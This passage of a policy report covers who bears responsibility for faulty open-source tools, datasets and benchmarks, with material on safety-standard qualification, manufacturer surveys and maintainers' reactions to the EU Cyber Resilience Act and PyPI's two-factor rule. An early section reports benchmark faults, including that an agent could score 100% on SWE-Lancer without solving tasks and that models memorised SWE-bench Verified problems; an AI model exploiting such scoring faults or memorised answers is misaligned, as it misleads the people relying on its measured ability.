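Zhu and colleagues then wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults. Part of it covers the tasks, which an agent should be able to complete only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Another part covers scoring, which should give a pass only when the agent has completed the task. The rest covers how the publisher reports results.

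Of the ten popular open benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had problems with their tasks, seven had problems with their scoring, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving a single task. KernelBench, which tests whether AI can write code for graphics processors, overstated the rate of correct answers by 31 percentage points because it tested the code on too few kinds of input.

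These faults are avoidable. The researchers used the checklist to improve a cybersecurity benchmark, CVE-Bench, during its development and reduced its overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

Even a careful initial review can miss a lot, as SWE-bench Verified shows. The original SWE-bench gives models real problems from 12 open Python projects and runs tests on their fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 that seemed sound. The resulting benchmark became a standard measure of how well AI models can program.

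In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. Most of these faults were tests that rejected correct solutions. One test, for instance, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

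OpenAI had chosen problems that were difficult for a model, so the rate of faulty problems among all 500 is probably lower. But even if the other 362 had no faults, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left very little room to measure further progress.

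The problems and solutions are public, so developers can easily include them in training data by accident. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of problems or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, so a firm might let it change important software without enough supervision. Tests that reject correct answers make a model look less capable, so its developer might fail to apply stricter safeguards when they become necessary. OpenAI describes tracking programming ability as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models.

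OpenAI recommends protecting published test data with passwords and is investing in tests that experts write privately. Private tests are harder for a model to memorise, but outsiders are less likely to find mistakes in them. Zhu and colleagues could examine τ-bench closely because it was open.

### Who maintains the tools

Organisations, rather than lone volunteers, are responsible for most of these tools. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains lm-eval-harness, and a research centre at Stanford University created HELM. The company Sierra published τ-bench. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, publishes Inspect, an open framework for testing AI models.

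The argument that a duty would drive away exhausted volunteers is therefore weaker here. A government institute can employ people to check its scoring code, and this one has a strong reason to, because it tests leading companies' models itself. But it publishes Inspect under the MIT License, which disclaims liability for the institute in the same terms as for a volunteer.

Responsibility is also hard to divide, because several parties can contribute to one score. Inspect runs tests that other people wrote. If the detector's result is wrong, the cause could be the framework, the recorded scenes, the scoring rule or the firm's settings. The firm might have caused the 30 time-outs by running the test on a slower computer than the one in the forklift.

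EU law doesn't clearly require the publisher to ensure correct scoring, because the CRA covers only the program's security and probably doesn't cover the recorded scenes at all.

The AI Act again places responsibility on the product maker. Article 10 requires the recruitment firm to use representative test data, and Article 15 requires it to declare its system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The firm would have to answer for a false accuracy figure even if a respected open-source tool had produced it. Some industrial safety standards also call for firms to show that they can trust their test tools.

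### Comparing the remedies

People have proposed several ways of dealing with faulty data and tests. Four of them would catch different problems.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Fault it could reveal or limit | Fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Dataset publisher | Too few crouching people, if the publisher counted them | Poisoned documents that nobody has noticed |
| Data bill of materials | Product makers and model publishers | Models trained on a dataset that someone later withdrew | Errors that nobody has reported |
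| Version recall | Publisher or hub | Continued downloads of a version known to be faulty | Private copies and models already trained |
| Independent re-scoring | Someone other than the tool's publisher | Time-outs counted as passes | Situations missing from the test |

A datasheet is the easiest way to show what a dataset leaves out. At five seconds a picture, the university lab could record people's postures in 10,000 pictures in about 14 hours, and no firm would have to repeat the count. The lab would only have to state what it had counted, not promise that the dataset was safe for forklifts. But the lab can't anticipate every use, and the next firm might need to know how many pictures show people in the rain.

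A data bill of materials lists the datasets and models behind a product. Garberding (2026) names two existing formats: the ML-BOM in the CycloneDX standard and the AI and dataset profiles in SPDX 3.0. According to CMS, the SBOM required by the CRA will presumably include an ML-BOM in practice. However, the Commission told its expert group in June that, under the CRA, SBOMs serve only to handle vulnerabilities. On that basis, a firm might have good reason to list a dataset that someone could have poisoned, but the law would hardly require it to list a dataset because photographs were missing from it.

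Such a list also depends on what upstream publishers disclose. If the detector firm starts from a downloaded model, it can record the model's name and version, but it can't list the datasets used to build the model unless the model's publisher has named them.

Recall works much better for tests than for datasets. After the foundation corrects its program, the detector firm can rerun all 1,000 scenes in less than ten minutes and learn that the failure rate is 5%, though it still has to repair the detectors it has sold. After a university corrects a dataset, each firm has to retrain its model before it can tell how much the correction helps.

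Somebody also has to warn the firms. Hugging Face lets publishers ask for contact details before people download a dataset, which would give the university a list of users to notify. The list wouldn't include anyone who got a copy elsewhere, and such copies kept MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC in use.

Independent re-scoring catches mistakes that a publisher has missed or has little reason to look for. For example, the research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark SWE-bench Verified on its own computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and uses only the 484 of its 500 problems that Epoch has validated on its own systems.

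If the detector firm saved the answer and response time for every scene, an outsider could recount the failures in minutes, without access to the model. With only the final figure of 2%, the outsider would have to repeat the whole test.

Recounting cannot reveal a failure in a situation that the test never included. If neither the training pictures nor the recorded scenes show anyone crouching, the detector could get a perfect score on every version of the test. Someone would have to record people crouching behind pallets in a warehouse, and the detector firm and its customers are the ones with a reason to do that.

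## Whether product makers can and do check components they did not write

Holding product makers responsible for every component works only if they can and do check code they didn't write. Makers of medical devices, cars and aircraft have built outside software into dangerous products for decades, under safety standards that set out how to do so.

### How regulated industries admit outside software

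IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software that wasn't developed for a medical device, which includes almost every open library. The standard dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, doesn't expect a second edition before about 2029.

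A manufacturer states what its device needs from the outside software and tests for that, but doesn't have to show that the software is good in general. It also checks that the device provides what the software needs, such as enough memory. According to the Johner Institute, some manufacturers try to specify a whole operating system when they only need to specify the functions they use, such as disk access. If a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must also review the published lists of known faults. The standard doesn't require it to audit whoever wrote the software.

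The US Food and Drug Administration is stricter. Under its 2023 guidance, makers of higher-risk devices should also show that the developers of outside software use sound methods and will keep maintaining it. A volunteer could rarely provide that evidence, but the Johner Institute reads the guidance as letting a manufacturer justify using the software by controlling the risk in other ways.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, ranks safety functions from ASIL A (least demanding) to ASIL D. Part 8 lets a manufacturer qualify an existing component by specifying what it should do, including in abnormal conditions, and testing it against that specification. The qualification is valid only for the version tested. ISO/PAS 8926, published in 2024, adds a route for existing software whose developers didn't follow ISO 26262. The work required under this route depends on the software's origin and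 complexity.

Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, requires very detailed specifications. Stewart, Paoloni and Wolber (2025), in *Linux Kernel Low Level Requirements*, quote its definition of a low-level requirement as one that programmers can turn into code "without further information". Few open projects have specifications this detailed. A companion document, DO-330, covers tools and has stricter rules for those that write aircraft code, which can introduce errors, than for those that only check it, which can only miss them.

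### Checking the library, step by step

IEC 62304 covers medical device software, but the pedestrian detector's maker could apply the standard's procedure to the volunteer's numerical library. The maker would start by recording the library's name, exact version and publisher, and the web page where people report faults.

Next the firm would write down what the forklift needs from the library. The forklift stops with 75 centimetres to spare, and the firm might allow 10 of those for errors in the library, leaving 65 for errors in the camera, the model and the brakes. The distance routine would then have to be accurate to within 10 centimetres at every distance up to 20 metres, and return a result within five milliseconds. The firm would also list the processor, memory and other libraries that the routine needs, and confirm that the detector has them.

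The firm would then read the reports of known faults. Suppose the library has 120 open reports, eight of them about the distance routine. One describes wrong results for images more than 4,000 pixels wide. The firm's camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide, so this fault can't occur, but the firm has to record that in case somebody later fits a camera that produces wider images.

The firm could test the routine by measuring real distances in a warehouse and comparing them with the library's results. It could also run the same calculation through a second, unrelated library on millions of inputs overnight and check every case where the two disagree. The two-metre rounding error would very probably show up.

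Since testing can miss things, the firm also has to limit the damage from a failure. IEC 62304 requires manufacturers assessing the danger of medical software to assume that it will fail. The firm could add a radar and have the forklift brake whenever the distances from the radar and the library differ by more than 50 centimetres. If a worker is 4.5 metres away and the library gives 6.5, the forklift brakes in time. This protects her even if nobody finds the rounding error, though the forklift will sometimes stop unnecessarily.

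After the sale, the firm keeps watching the fault reports. If a serious one appears, it can install a corrected version, switch to another library, turn off the affected function or tell customers to stop using the detector.

Product makers can do all of this without the volunteer's help, but it is tedious. In *Documenting Software of Unknown Provenance (SOUP) for IEC 62304*, Eidel (2021) introduces the paperwork for ordinary web libraries with "Ready for some pain?" *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, an account from a radiotherapy unit, describes a major difference in time and cost between the lowest safety class and the next one up.

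### Checking the test program

The firm could apply the ISO 26262 rules on tools to the foundation's test program. It would first ask whether a fault in the program could hide a dangerous error in the detector, as counting time-outs as passes does. It would then ask how likely somebody would be to notice. If the firm relies on the program alone, nobody is likely to, so the program falls into the most demanding of three categories and the firm has to qualify it before trusting its scores. If the firm also drives real forklifts at dummies, it has another chance to notice, and the category may be lower.

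One way to qualify a tool is to test it on cases with known answers, such as the dummy detector that never returns a result. The firm could add a detector that is always right, which should have a failure rate of 0%, and two that should have a rate of 100%, one that always misses the person and one that answers a tenth of a second too late. Writing and running all four would take perhaps a day.

DO-330 would lead to much the same test. The program can't put an error into the detector, so it would normally belong in the lowest of five levels, where the user states what the tool should do and checks that it does, without needing the developers' design records. A stricter level can apply if the firm uses the program's results to justify skipping other checks.

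### What ELISA has achieved for Linux

Linux is far larger than a distance routine, and many companies want to use it in cars, aircraft and medical devices. Since 2019 they have worked on this together in ELISA, a Linux Foundation project. Ahmann (2026), in *ELISA Project Overview*, acknowledges that the project can't make anyone's system safe or relieve a company of its legal obligations or liabilities.

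One ELISA group studies how Linux could fail, for instance by letting one program interfere with another's memory. According to ELISA's *Recap* (2026), the group has also traced which parts of Linux real applications use, to find the smallest version that a safety-critical product needs. The group doesn't certify products or write their safety arguments.

Paoloni, Wolber and Stewart (2026) tried to supply the written requirements that Linux lacks. *Defining Linux Kernel Requirements and Test Specifications out of the Kernel Tree* describes their work on the part of the kernel (the core of Linux) that records events for debugging. Writing down what each function should do exposed a bug and a redundant setting, which led developers to simplify the code. The group also learned that outsiders can easily mistake a deliberate feature for a bug, and began documenting the conditions under which each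 function works.

The group then submitted requirements and matching tests for /dev/mem, a part of Linux that gives programs direct access to memory. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer (Greg KH, 2025), asked exactly which functions needed such documents, who would write them and who would maintain them. He recalled an earlier campaign to put a standard licence label on every file. Companies had demanded the labels without paying for the work, and "when the work got hard, everyone ran away".

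In February 2026 ELISA submitted a version with as little formal language as possible, and the maintainers rejected that too. The project now keeps its requirements and tests in a separate repository. Paoloni and Stewart (2026) attribute this decision to objections to making the documentation even an optional part of kernel development.

With a separate repository, ELISA no longer needs the maintainers' agreement, but somebody has to update the repository whenever the kernel changes. In June 2026 Paoloni and colleagues still listed filling it as a future step. ELISA has shown that outsiders can find real faults in code by writing requirements for it, but it has covered only a tiny part of Linux.

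A single company, Red Hat, has gone further by paying for the work. It sells supported versions of Linux, and in 2021 it set out to get a Linux system for cars certified under ISO 26262. In June 2024 the certification company exida approved the Linux math library, an open numerical library similar to the volunteer's, at level ASIL B, and in May 2025 it approved Red Hat's whole in-vehicle system at the same level. Car makers have to follow a list of conditions, and the approval covers only named hardware, starting with one Renesas chip.

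This is good evidence that a well-funded firm can check open software on its own. But it took four years, and ASIL B is only the second-lowest of the four levels. According to Red Hat's *Functional safety and continuous certification on Linux*, renewing approval as fast as the software changes is a significant engineering effort and might require changes to the certification process itself.

### Where the methods fail for machine learning

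PyTorch offers thousands of mathematical operations, and no firm could qualify all of them. But a finished detector might use only 40, and the firm can usually export its trained model to a much smaller program that contains little else. The firm then needs PyTorch only to build the model, not to run it. A fault in PyTorch would tend to produce a worse model, which the firm might notice when it tests the detector.

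Frequent releases are a bigger problem, because a qualification covers only one version. If qualifying a library takes ten working days and a new version comes out every week, keeping up takes 520 working days a year, more than two engineers' time. Most of each ten days would be spent reading what has changed and deciding whether it matters, because rerunning the automatic tests takes little work. The firm can stay on one version and copy in only the fixes it needs, but then it must maintain a private copy.

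The same calculation can also give different results on different hardware. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of small units, and different chips split them differently.

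The differences are usually tiny, but a system that brakes when its estimated probability of a person is at least 50% could compute 50.01% on one chip and 49.99% on another. To deal with this, the firm can require results to match within a stated tolerance instead of exactly, and repeat its tests on the chip it will sell.

The lack of written requirements is much harder to overcome. The right answer for a distance routine is defined mathematically, but nobody can write a complete rule for which images contain a person. The draft second edition of IEC 62304, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, keeps the existing rules on software of unknown provenance (SOUP) but excludes data quality and the validation of behaviour that emerges from training.

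*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that many open language models would count as SOUP (software of unknown provenance) in a medical device, and that device makers need better documentation from the models' publishers in order to test them. Without it, a maker has to rely mainly on trying the model out. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a model for detecting people in images misses fewer than one person in 1,000, a maker needs about 3,000 test images without a miss. For one in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. Either result applies only to scenes like those in the test.

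### Choosing what to check

No firm could fully check every component. The reference stack of AI software described earlier contains 11,508 packages. At two days each, checking them all would take about 23,000 working days, or a year's work for about 105 engineers. A firm that spends ten days on each of the 40 packages that affect braking needs 400 working days, or less than a year's work for two engineers.

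This only works if a fault in the other packages can't affect the brakes. ISO 26262 calls this "freedom from interference", and it is why ELISA studies memory isolation and why Red Hat had to prove that an entertainment program can't disturb a safety function. Isolation protects well against accidents but less well against malicious packages, since the attacks on LiteLLM and Ultralytics could do damage on a developer's computer before any product existed.

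AI tools are making careful checks less work. LWN reported in March 2026 that Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed changes to Linux, found 53% of a set of 1,000 bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. A product maker could use such a system on the libraries it depends on, but it would have to rule out false alarms and decide which of the real bugs matter for its product, such as a forklift.

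### What manufacturers report doing

The best recent figures on ordinary practice come from a Linux Foundation web survey carried out in January 2026. It had 843 respondents, but only 194 to 219 answered the questions for manufacturers. The foundation recruited respondents through its subscribers, partner communities and social media, so they probably know more about open source than the average manufacturer does. Lawson compares the answers with those from January 2025.

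| Manufacturers' answers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Produce an SBOM for every product | 34% | 32% |
| Produce an SBOM for some products | 25% | 29% |
| Regularly assess the security of open components | 38% | 34% |
| Usually wait for the project to fix a vulnerability | 46% | 51% |
| Usually patch the component themselves | 20% | 23% |
| Usually rely on a paid, supported version | 9% | 5% |
| Already send security fixes to the projects they use | 16% | 19% |

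None of these changes is large enough to mean much. Even if both groups were random samples, the rise from 46% to 51% could reflect a true change anywhere from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 15. The figures show no sign of improvement in a year when manufacturers were supposed to be preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act.

Lawson's description of the 51% as relying "passively" on others may be too harsh. Taking the official fix is often the right choice, because the firm avoids keeping a private copy of the component. The question also asked what firms usually do, so a firm that watches for the fix and installs it the same day would give the same answer as one that forgets about the problem. Another 47% said they rely on published updates or community reports to judge a component's security, which could be enough under the CRA for a low-risk component.

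Few manufacturers seem to share the cost of checks by buying from companies such as Red Hat, since only 5% usually rely on a supported version.

41% of manufacturers expected to comply with the CRA by December 2027, and 39% didn't know when they would. The rest were still working out a timeline or expected to be late. The manufacturers answered before the Commission published its guidance and before the duty to report attacks began in September, so some will have made progress since. The Linux Foundation has an interest in the result, because it offers training on the CRA and wants companies to contribute to its projects.

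### Late warnings and incomplete lists

Surveys rely on what people say about their own employers, but Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025) used public records in *Tracing Vulnerability Propagation Across Open Source Software Ecosystems*. They followed 84,520 known vulnerabilities through 28 collections of software and security reports, such as PyPI, GitHub and Debian. For the 55,845 that appeared in more than one collection, the median time between first and last appearance was about two years, and the mean was three. Severe vulnerabilities didn't spread through the records any faster than minor ones.

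That measures how slowly warnings spread, not how long firms take to act on them. A single late collection can produce a long delay, so most users probably heard much sooner. But a firm that takes its operating system from one collection and its Python libraries from another can't assume that warnings from both will arrive at the same time. In the language-model projects that Liu and colleagues examined, fixes were rare even where vulnerable versions were common.

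Automatic scanners help less than their users might expect. *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Java projects in which the average accuracy score for finding vulnerabilities was as low as 0.475, where 1 is perfect. A scanner would get about that score if it found half of the real vulnerabilities and slightly more than half of its alarms were false.

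A list of components doesn't ensure that anyone updates them either. *Leveraging MDS2 and SBOM data for LLM-assisted vulnerability analysis of medical devices* analysed the SBOMs of medical devices and found more than 4,300 software versions from over 1,450 vendors. The oldest server system listed was Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2015. The medical device industry has had rules on outside software since 2006.

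Software bills of materials (SBOMs) for AI products are often incomplete. Most SBOM generators read the record of installed packages, so they miss a model that the program downloads from a hub when it starts, and the data behind that model. In October 2026 the Linux Foundation released a first SBOM framework for the car industry to make automotive software easier to trace.

### Ability, incentive or time

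Product makers leave some components unchecked because they cannot check them. No maker can fully check a downloaded model whose training data is secret. Small firms have few people to check anything, yet in Lawson's survey, 62% of small and medium-sized firms said open source made up more than three quarters of their products, compared with 35% of larger organisations.

But a lack of ability can't explain the figures on SBOMs. Free tools produce them automatically, and the 29% of manufacturers that make one for only some of their products evidently know how. Yang and colleagues interviewed 15 people at nine companies, including makers of AI chips, and concluded that the lasting problem was weak internal organisation rather than a shortage of tools. Interviewees described slow approvals and conflicts between security staff and developers. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these problems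 are, but the findings are consistent with the survey.

Incentives seem to matter more. A medical-device maker reviews the known faults in its libraries because otherwise it may not get approval to sell the device. Most software firms have never faced such a condition, and in January 2026 the CRA's fines were still almost two years away. The cost doesn't look prohibitive, since 40% of manufacturers planned to raise prices to cover compliance, and those that had settled on a figure expected to raise them by an average of 4%.

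Some firms were probably waiting, because the technical standards that will spell out the CRA's requirements weren't finished and 41% of the respondents who had heard of the law didn't know whether their organisation had to comply. For big components, the delay comes from the engineering work itself, as Red Hat's four years show.

If weak incentives are the main reason manufacturers don't check components, the share with a software bill of materials for every product should rise sharply once fines under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) become possible in December 2027. The number that test whether a library calculates distances correctly may not rise, because the CRA probably doesn't require this. For a forklift, the pressure to run that test has to come from the machinery rules and the prospect of compensating an injured worker.

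## How volunteer maintainers respond to legal and compliance pressure

A product maker that faces fines from December 2027 will want to know more about its components, and asking the volunteers who wrote them is often the quickest way to find out. How volunteers react could decide whether placing a duty on them saves money. In the earlier invented example of 2,000 firms sharing one library, a duty on the maintainer was worthwhile only if the chance of driving the maintainer away was below 4.9%.

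People who warn that volunteers will leave often don't distinguish between pressure from laws, platforms and companies. A law can make a maintainer pay compensation or a fine. A platform such as PyPI can refuse to publish a release until the maintainer follows its rules. A company has no power over a maintainer it doesn't pay, but it can send a questionnaire with a deadline. Most of the evidence on laws comes from asking people how they feel or what they plan to do, while the evidence on platforms and companies is mostly about what maintainers did.

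### What volunteers say about the Cyber Resilience Act

The Linux Foundation survey on manufacturers' checks also included 109 people who develop open-source software non-commercially. Lawson compares their answers with those of 126 people surveyed a year earlier.

| Volunteers' answers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The CRA doesn't apply to my contributions | 24% | 27% |
| It possibly applies, but I'm not sure | 59% | 61% |
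| I believe it may affect me | 17% | 13% |
| I will continue contributing as usual | 58% | 58% |
| I'm concerned but will continue for now | 25% | 22% |
| I'm thinking about reducing or stopping | 5% | 6% |
| I don't know whether I will reconsider | 16% | 15% |
| Clear information would reassure me | 75% | 59% |
| It depends on the guidance | 20% | 36% |

These are opinions and intentions. The 6% who were thinking about reducing or stopping their contributions were six or seven people, and some may carry on as before or contribute only a little less. Even if the 109 respondents had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. They weren't, and people who had already given up open source were unlikely to answer.

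The law also gives most of the respondents no duties, although only 27% thought it didn't apply to them. The survey therefore measures worry about a possible duty rather than how people respond to one they actually have.

Some of that worry may have faded. In January 2026, 70% of the volunteers wanted an explanation of how the CRA applies to individuals, and 69% wanted examples. The European Commission published draft guidance in March, with examples close to their situation, and the final version in July.

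The share of respondents who said clear information would reassure them fell from 75% to 59%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in the share who said it would depend on the guidance. Respondents may have become more sceptical, or the foundation may have reached different people.

Only 28 stewards answered, so a few organisations could change the results. Of these, 61% had a security policy for their projects, compared with 74% of 34 stewards in 2025, but the difference could easily be chance. Lawson describes steward-run projects as on track to meet their obligations, which seems generous, because only two of the 28 stewards had documents ready to show an authority. Half said they needed financial support and 39% wanted legal help. We can't tell from these answers whether an organisation would stop supporting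 a project.

inno³'s *CRA and Open Source*, a small French survey, found similar worries. It covered 70 people from open-source communities and businesses, only half of whom finished the questionnaire. On a scale of 1 to 10, 41% rated their preparation at 4 or below. In open-ended answers, their main concern was managing liability for open-source products. They also feared the cost for small projects and didn't know where volunteering ended and commercial supply began. Many respondents ran businesses that the law covers, so their concerns can't be taken as those of volunteers.

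### Evidence from laws already in force

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so there is now a record of how developers responded to it. Franke, Brantly and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance*, examined 31,462 proposed code changes on GitHub. Half mentioned the GDPR, and the rest came from the same projects but didn't.

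The median GDPR-related change added 57 lines of code and touched four files, while the median for other changes was 19 lines and two files. The median time open was 418 days for GDPR-related changes and less than two days for others. Despite this gap, the study's test statistic implies that a randomly chosen GDPR-related change stayed open longer than a randomly chosen other change only about 57% of the time. Franke and colleagues describe all the effects as statistically significant but small.

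The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the law, either, because writing code that deletes a user's data on request takes more work than correcting a spelling mistake, whether or not a law requires it.

Franke and colleagues also surveyed 56 open-source developers, 41 of whom said the GDPR had affected their development work. Twenty-two expressed negative views of the law and eight positive ones. One wrote that "we lost a complete year to be ready". Most of the 56 had answered calls for participants on Twitter and Reddit, which may have attracted people with strong feelings.

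The developers' discussions on GitHub didn't show the same hostility. Franke and colleagues used three programs to rate the tone of the text, and two rated GDPR-related changes as significantly more positive than other changes. This suggests that people can dislike a law when asked about it and still do the work it requires, but the evidence is weak because such programs can misread technical language ("fatal" is an ordinary word in programming).

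The study couldn't count maintainers who quit because of the GDPR, since anyone who deleted a project would have left no GDPR-related change to examine. The GDPR also differs from a duty to check a library because it regulates the handling of personal data, which a library for measuring distances may never process.

Outside software, legislators have acted on the belief that liability deters volunteers. The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid helpers of non-profits and public bodies from claims of ordinary negligence, but it wouldn't protect someone who publishes a library on their own. Walmart's reluctance to donate food also suggests that liability discourages giving, though a supermarket chain with lawyers may weigh the risk quite differently from a hobbyist programmer.

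### PyPI's two-factor rule

Platforms have imposed requirements on far more people. In July 2022 PyPI announced that maintainers of its most downloaded projects, the top 1%, would soon have to use two-factor authentication, which means proving their identity with a code or a physical key as well as a password. The requirement applied to 3,818 projects and 8,218 accounts, according to Vumetric's *PyPI mandates 2FA for critical projects, developer pushes back* (2022). Google paid for 4,000 free security keys, Fiedler recalls in *2FA Required for PyPI* (2024).

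Markus Unterwaditzer maintained one of these projects, a small library called atomicwrites. He deleted it from PyPI and uploaded a new version, which reset its download count. TechTarget's *PyPI phishing renews call for mandatory 2FA, package signing* reproduces his post saying "now it's no longer a critical project".

Deleting atomicwrites, which the popular testing tool pytest depended on, also removed the library's old versions. Unterwaditzer then asked PyPI to restore them. An administrator spent about an hour recovering 35 files by hand, according to Stufft's *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI?* (2022).

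Unterwaditzer gave up the library soon afterwards. In his notice in *python-atomicwrites*, he blamed PyPI's demand and "the mess resulting from a stunt of mine", and added that Python's built-in functions would probably be enough for most users. He did withdraw in response to a rule, but the library was fairly easy to replace.

The dispute went beyond the few minutes needed to set up a second login step. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, objected that maintainers don't choose to make a package critical, since it becomes critical when other people adopt it. He also feared that more demands would follow. *Yes, I have opinions on your open source contributions*, by another experienced Python developer, replies that PyPI is itself an open-source project run mostly by volunteers. If nobody may demand anything of a volunteer, maintainers can't dictate the terms on which PyPI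 publishes their work.

Some maintainers said that only companies would benefit from the rule. PyPI (2023) answered that individual developers are more exposed to an attack, since they have no security staff and usually no insurance. The same post acknowledges that some people responded to the 2022 announcement by distributing their code elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. At the break-even withdrawal rate of 4.9%, about 187 of the 3,818 critical projects would have left. Stufft described the objectors as "a handful of people".

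PyPI extended its two-factor authentication requirement to all users on 1 January 2024. By August, more than 140,000 users had enabled it, up from about 28,000 in July 2022. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024) puts this at about 80% of users who had logged in since January. The other 20% couldn't publish anything until they enrolled, but they hadn't necessarily withdrawn a component, since many account holders have no project to maintain.

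By the end of 2025, more than 52% of active users had adopted phishing-resistant two-factor authentication, according to PyPI (2025).

GitHub introduced a similar rule in 2023, and its figure is more useful because it counts only people who contribute code. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had complied, and that more were still enrolling. Even if all the others had quit because of the rule, only a little over 5% would have withdrawn. The true rate was probably much lower, since some of them had surely stopped using their accounts for other reasons.

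Package signing follows a similar pattern. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared registries with different policies on whether maintainers must sign their packages. Maven, a registry for Java software that requires signatures, had almost complete compliance. On PyPI, signing became less common after the registry stopped emphasising it. The first signature was the hardest, and maintainers who had signed once usually kept signing. The study covers only published packages, so it leaves out anyone whom Maven's rule discouraged from publishing there.

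PyPI and GitHub show that most maintainers will accept a small, one-off task even when it is mandatory. Neither platform asked them to review thousands of lines of code or to pay if they missed something.

A registry can also reduce the harm when a maintainer leaves. PyPI's terms give it permanent permission to distribute whatever people upload. Stufft cited the atomicwrites case in proposing that maintainers lose the ability to delete whole projects, partly because a stranger could register a deleted project's name. Another maintainer in the discussion warned that taking power away from unpaid people might lead some to sabotage their packages. Keeping old versions available gives users time to find a replacement, but it doesn't get anyone to fix new flaws.

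### Questionnaires and machine-written reports

curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, has faced two kinds of informal pressure. In July 2025 its creator, Daniel Stenberg, published a compliance request from a company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Gooding (2025), in *Open Source Maintainers Feeling the Weight of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act*, links the request to the company's preparations for the CRA. It contained nine questions about a version from December 2022, and the company wanted answers within two weeks.

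Stenberg refused to spend his spare time on this for free and suggested that the company buy a support contract from wolfSSL. The CRA gave the company no right to his answers. Refusing did him little harm, and he went on maintaining curl. A less well-known maintainer might have found it harder to refuse, or might not have known that they could.

In January 2026 curl also ended its bug bounty, which for six years had paid people for reporting security flaws. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, as people submitted reports written by AI. At an hour per report, finding one real flaw took 20 or 30 hours instead of six. The project had once received seven reports within 16 hours.

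In this case curl's developers closed the bounty but kept the software available. No law had required the bounty or caused the flood of reports. It is easy to mistake the closure for a sign of regulatory pressure because AI-written reports became common just as companies began preparing for the CRA.

Afroz and colleagues looked for the same pressure in 294 widely used projects, which together had more than two million proposed changes and reported issues. They estimated how each measure would have developed without the spread of AI tools in 2025 and compared that with what happened. The number of proposed changes rose, but projects accepted a smaller share of them. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18% lower than expected.

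The method can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in 2025, though people writing on blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for mentors also blamed AI. Afroz and colleagues then interviewed 11 maintainers and surveyed 229 people involved in open source about possible responses. Communities tended to favour low-effort defensive measures, such as restricting who may contribute. These measures protect maintainers' time now but keep out newcomers who might have become maintainers later.

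Some maintainers stay but don't comply. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2024) surveyed 80 maintainers whose projects had had a known vulnerability, and interviewed 22 of them. Some ignored reports of flaws. Many didn't use GitHub's free security features because they didn't know about them or thought them unnecessary.

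The earlier calculation assumed that every maintainer who stays does the check. If 30% of maintainers stayed but ignored the duty, the firms using their libraries would have to do the checks themselves. In the 2,000-firm example, the highest acceptable chance of withdrawal would fall from 4.9% to about 3.4%.

### How libxml2 lost its maintainer

libxml2, a library for reading structured documents in the XML format, shows what steady informal pressure can do to one person. Apple, Google and Microsoft all use it in their products. Brockmeier (2025), in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*, describes how Nick Wellnhofer gradually took over from the library's original author, who had become too busy.

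Wellnhofer had paid for his work partly with rewards from Google for finding flaws. He stepped down in July 2021 when that income shrank. He returned in January 2022 after a donation from Google, which appears to have been $10,000 and to have covered that year's maintenance. By mid-2025 the project had received about $11,000 in donations altogether.

On 8 May 2025 Wellnhofer announced that he would no longer keep security flaws secret until a fix was ready. Maintainers normally agree to this embargo so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before it is fixed. He was spending several unpaid hours a week on security reports. The day before the announcement, a researcher at a security company had filed three reports. In one, the researcher requested an official vulnerability number and an expected fix date but didn't provide a fix.

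Under the new policy, Wellnhofer would publish reports immediately and fix the flaws when somebody had time. He also stopped maintaining a related library, libxslt. Michael Catanzaro, who contributes to the GNOME desktop project, worried that attackers would exploit the published flaws, but he agreed that wealthy companies with a stake in libxml2 should help maintain it. Wellnhofer offered to train new maintainers but said there were no candidates.

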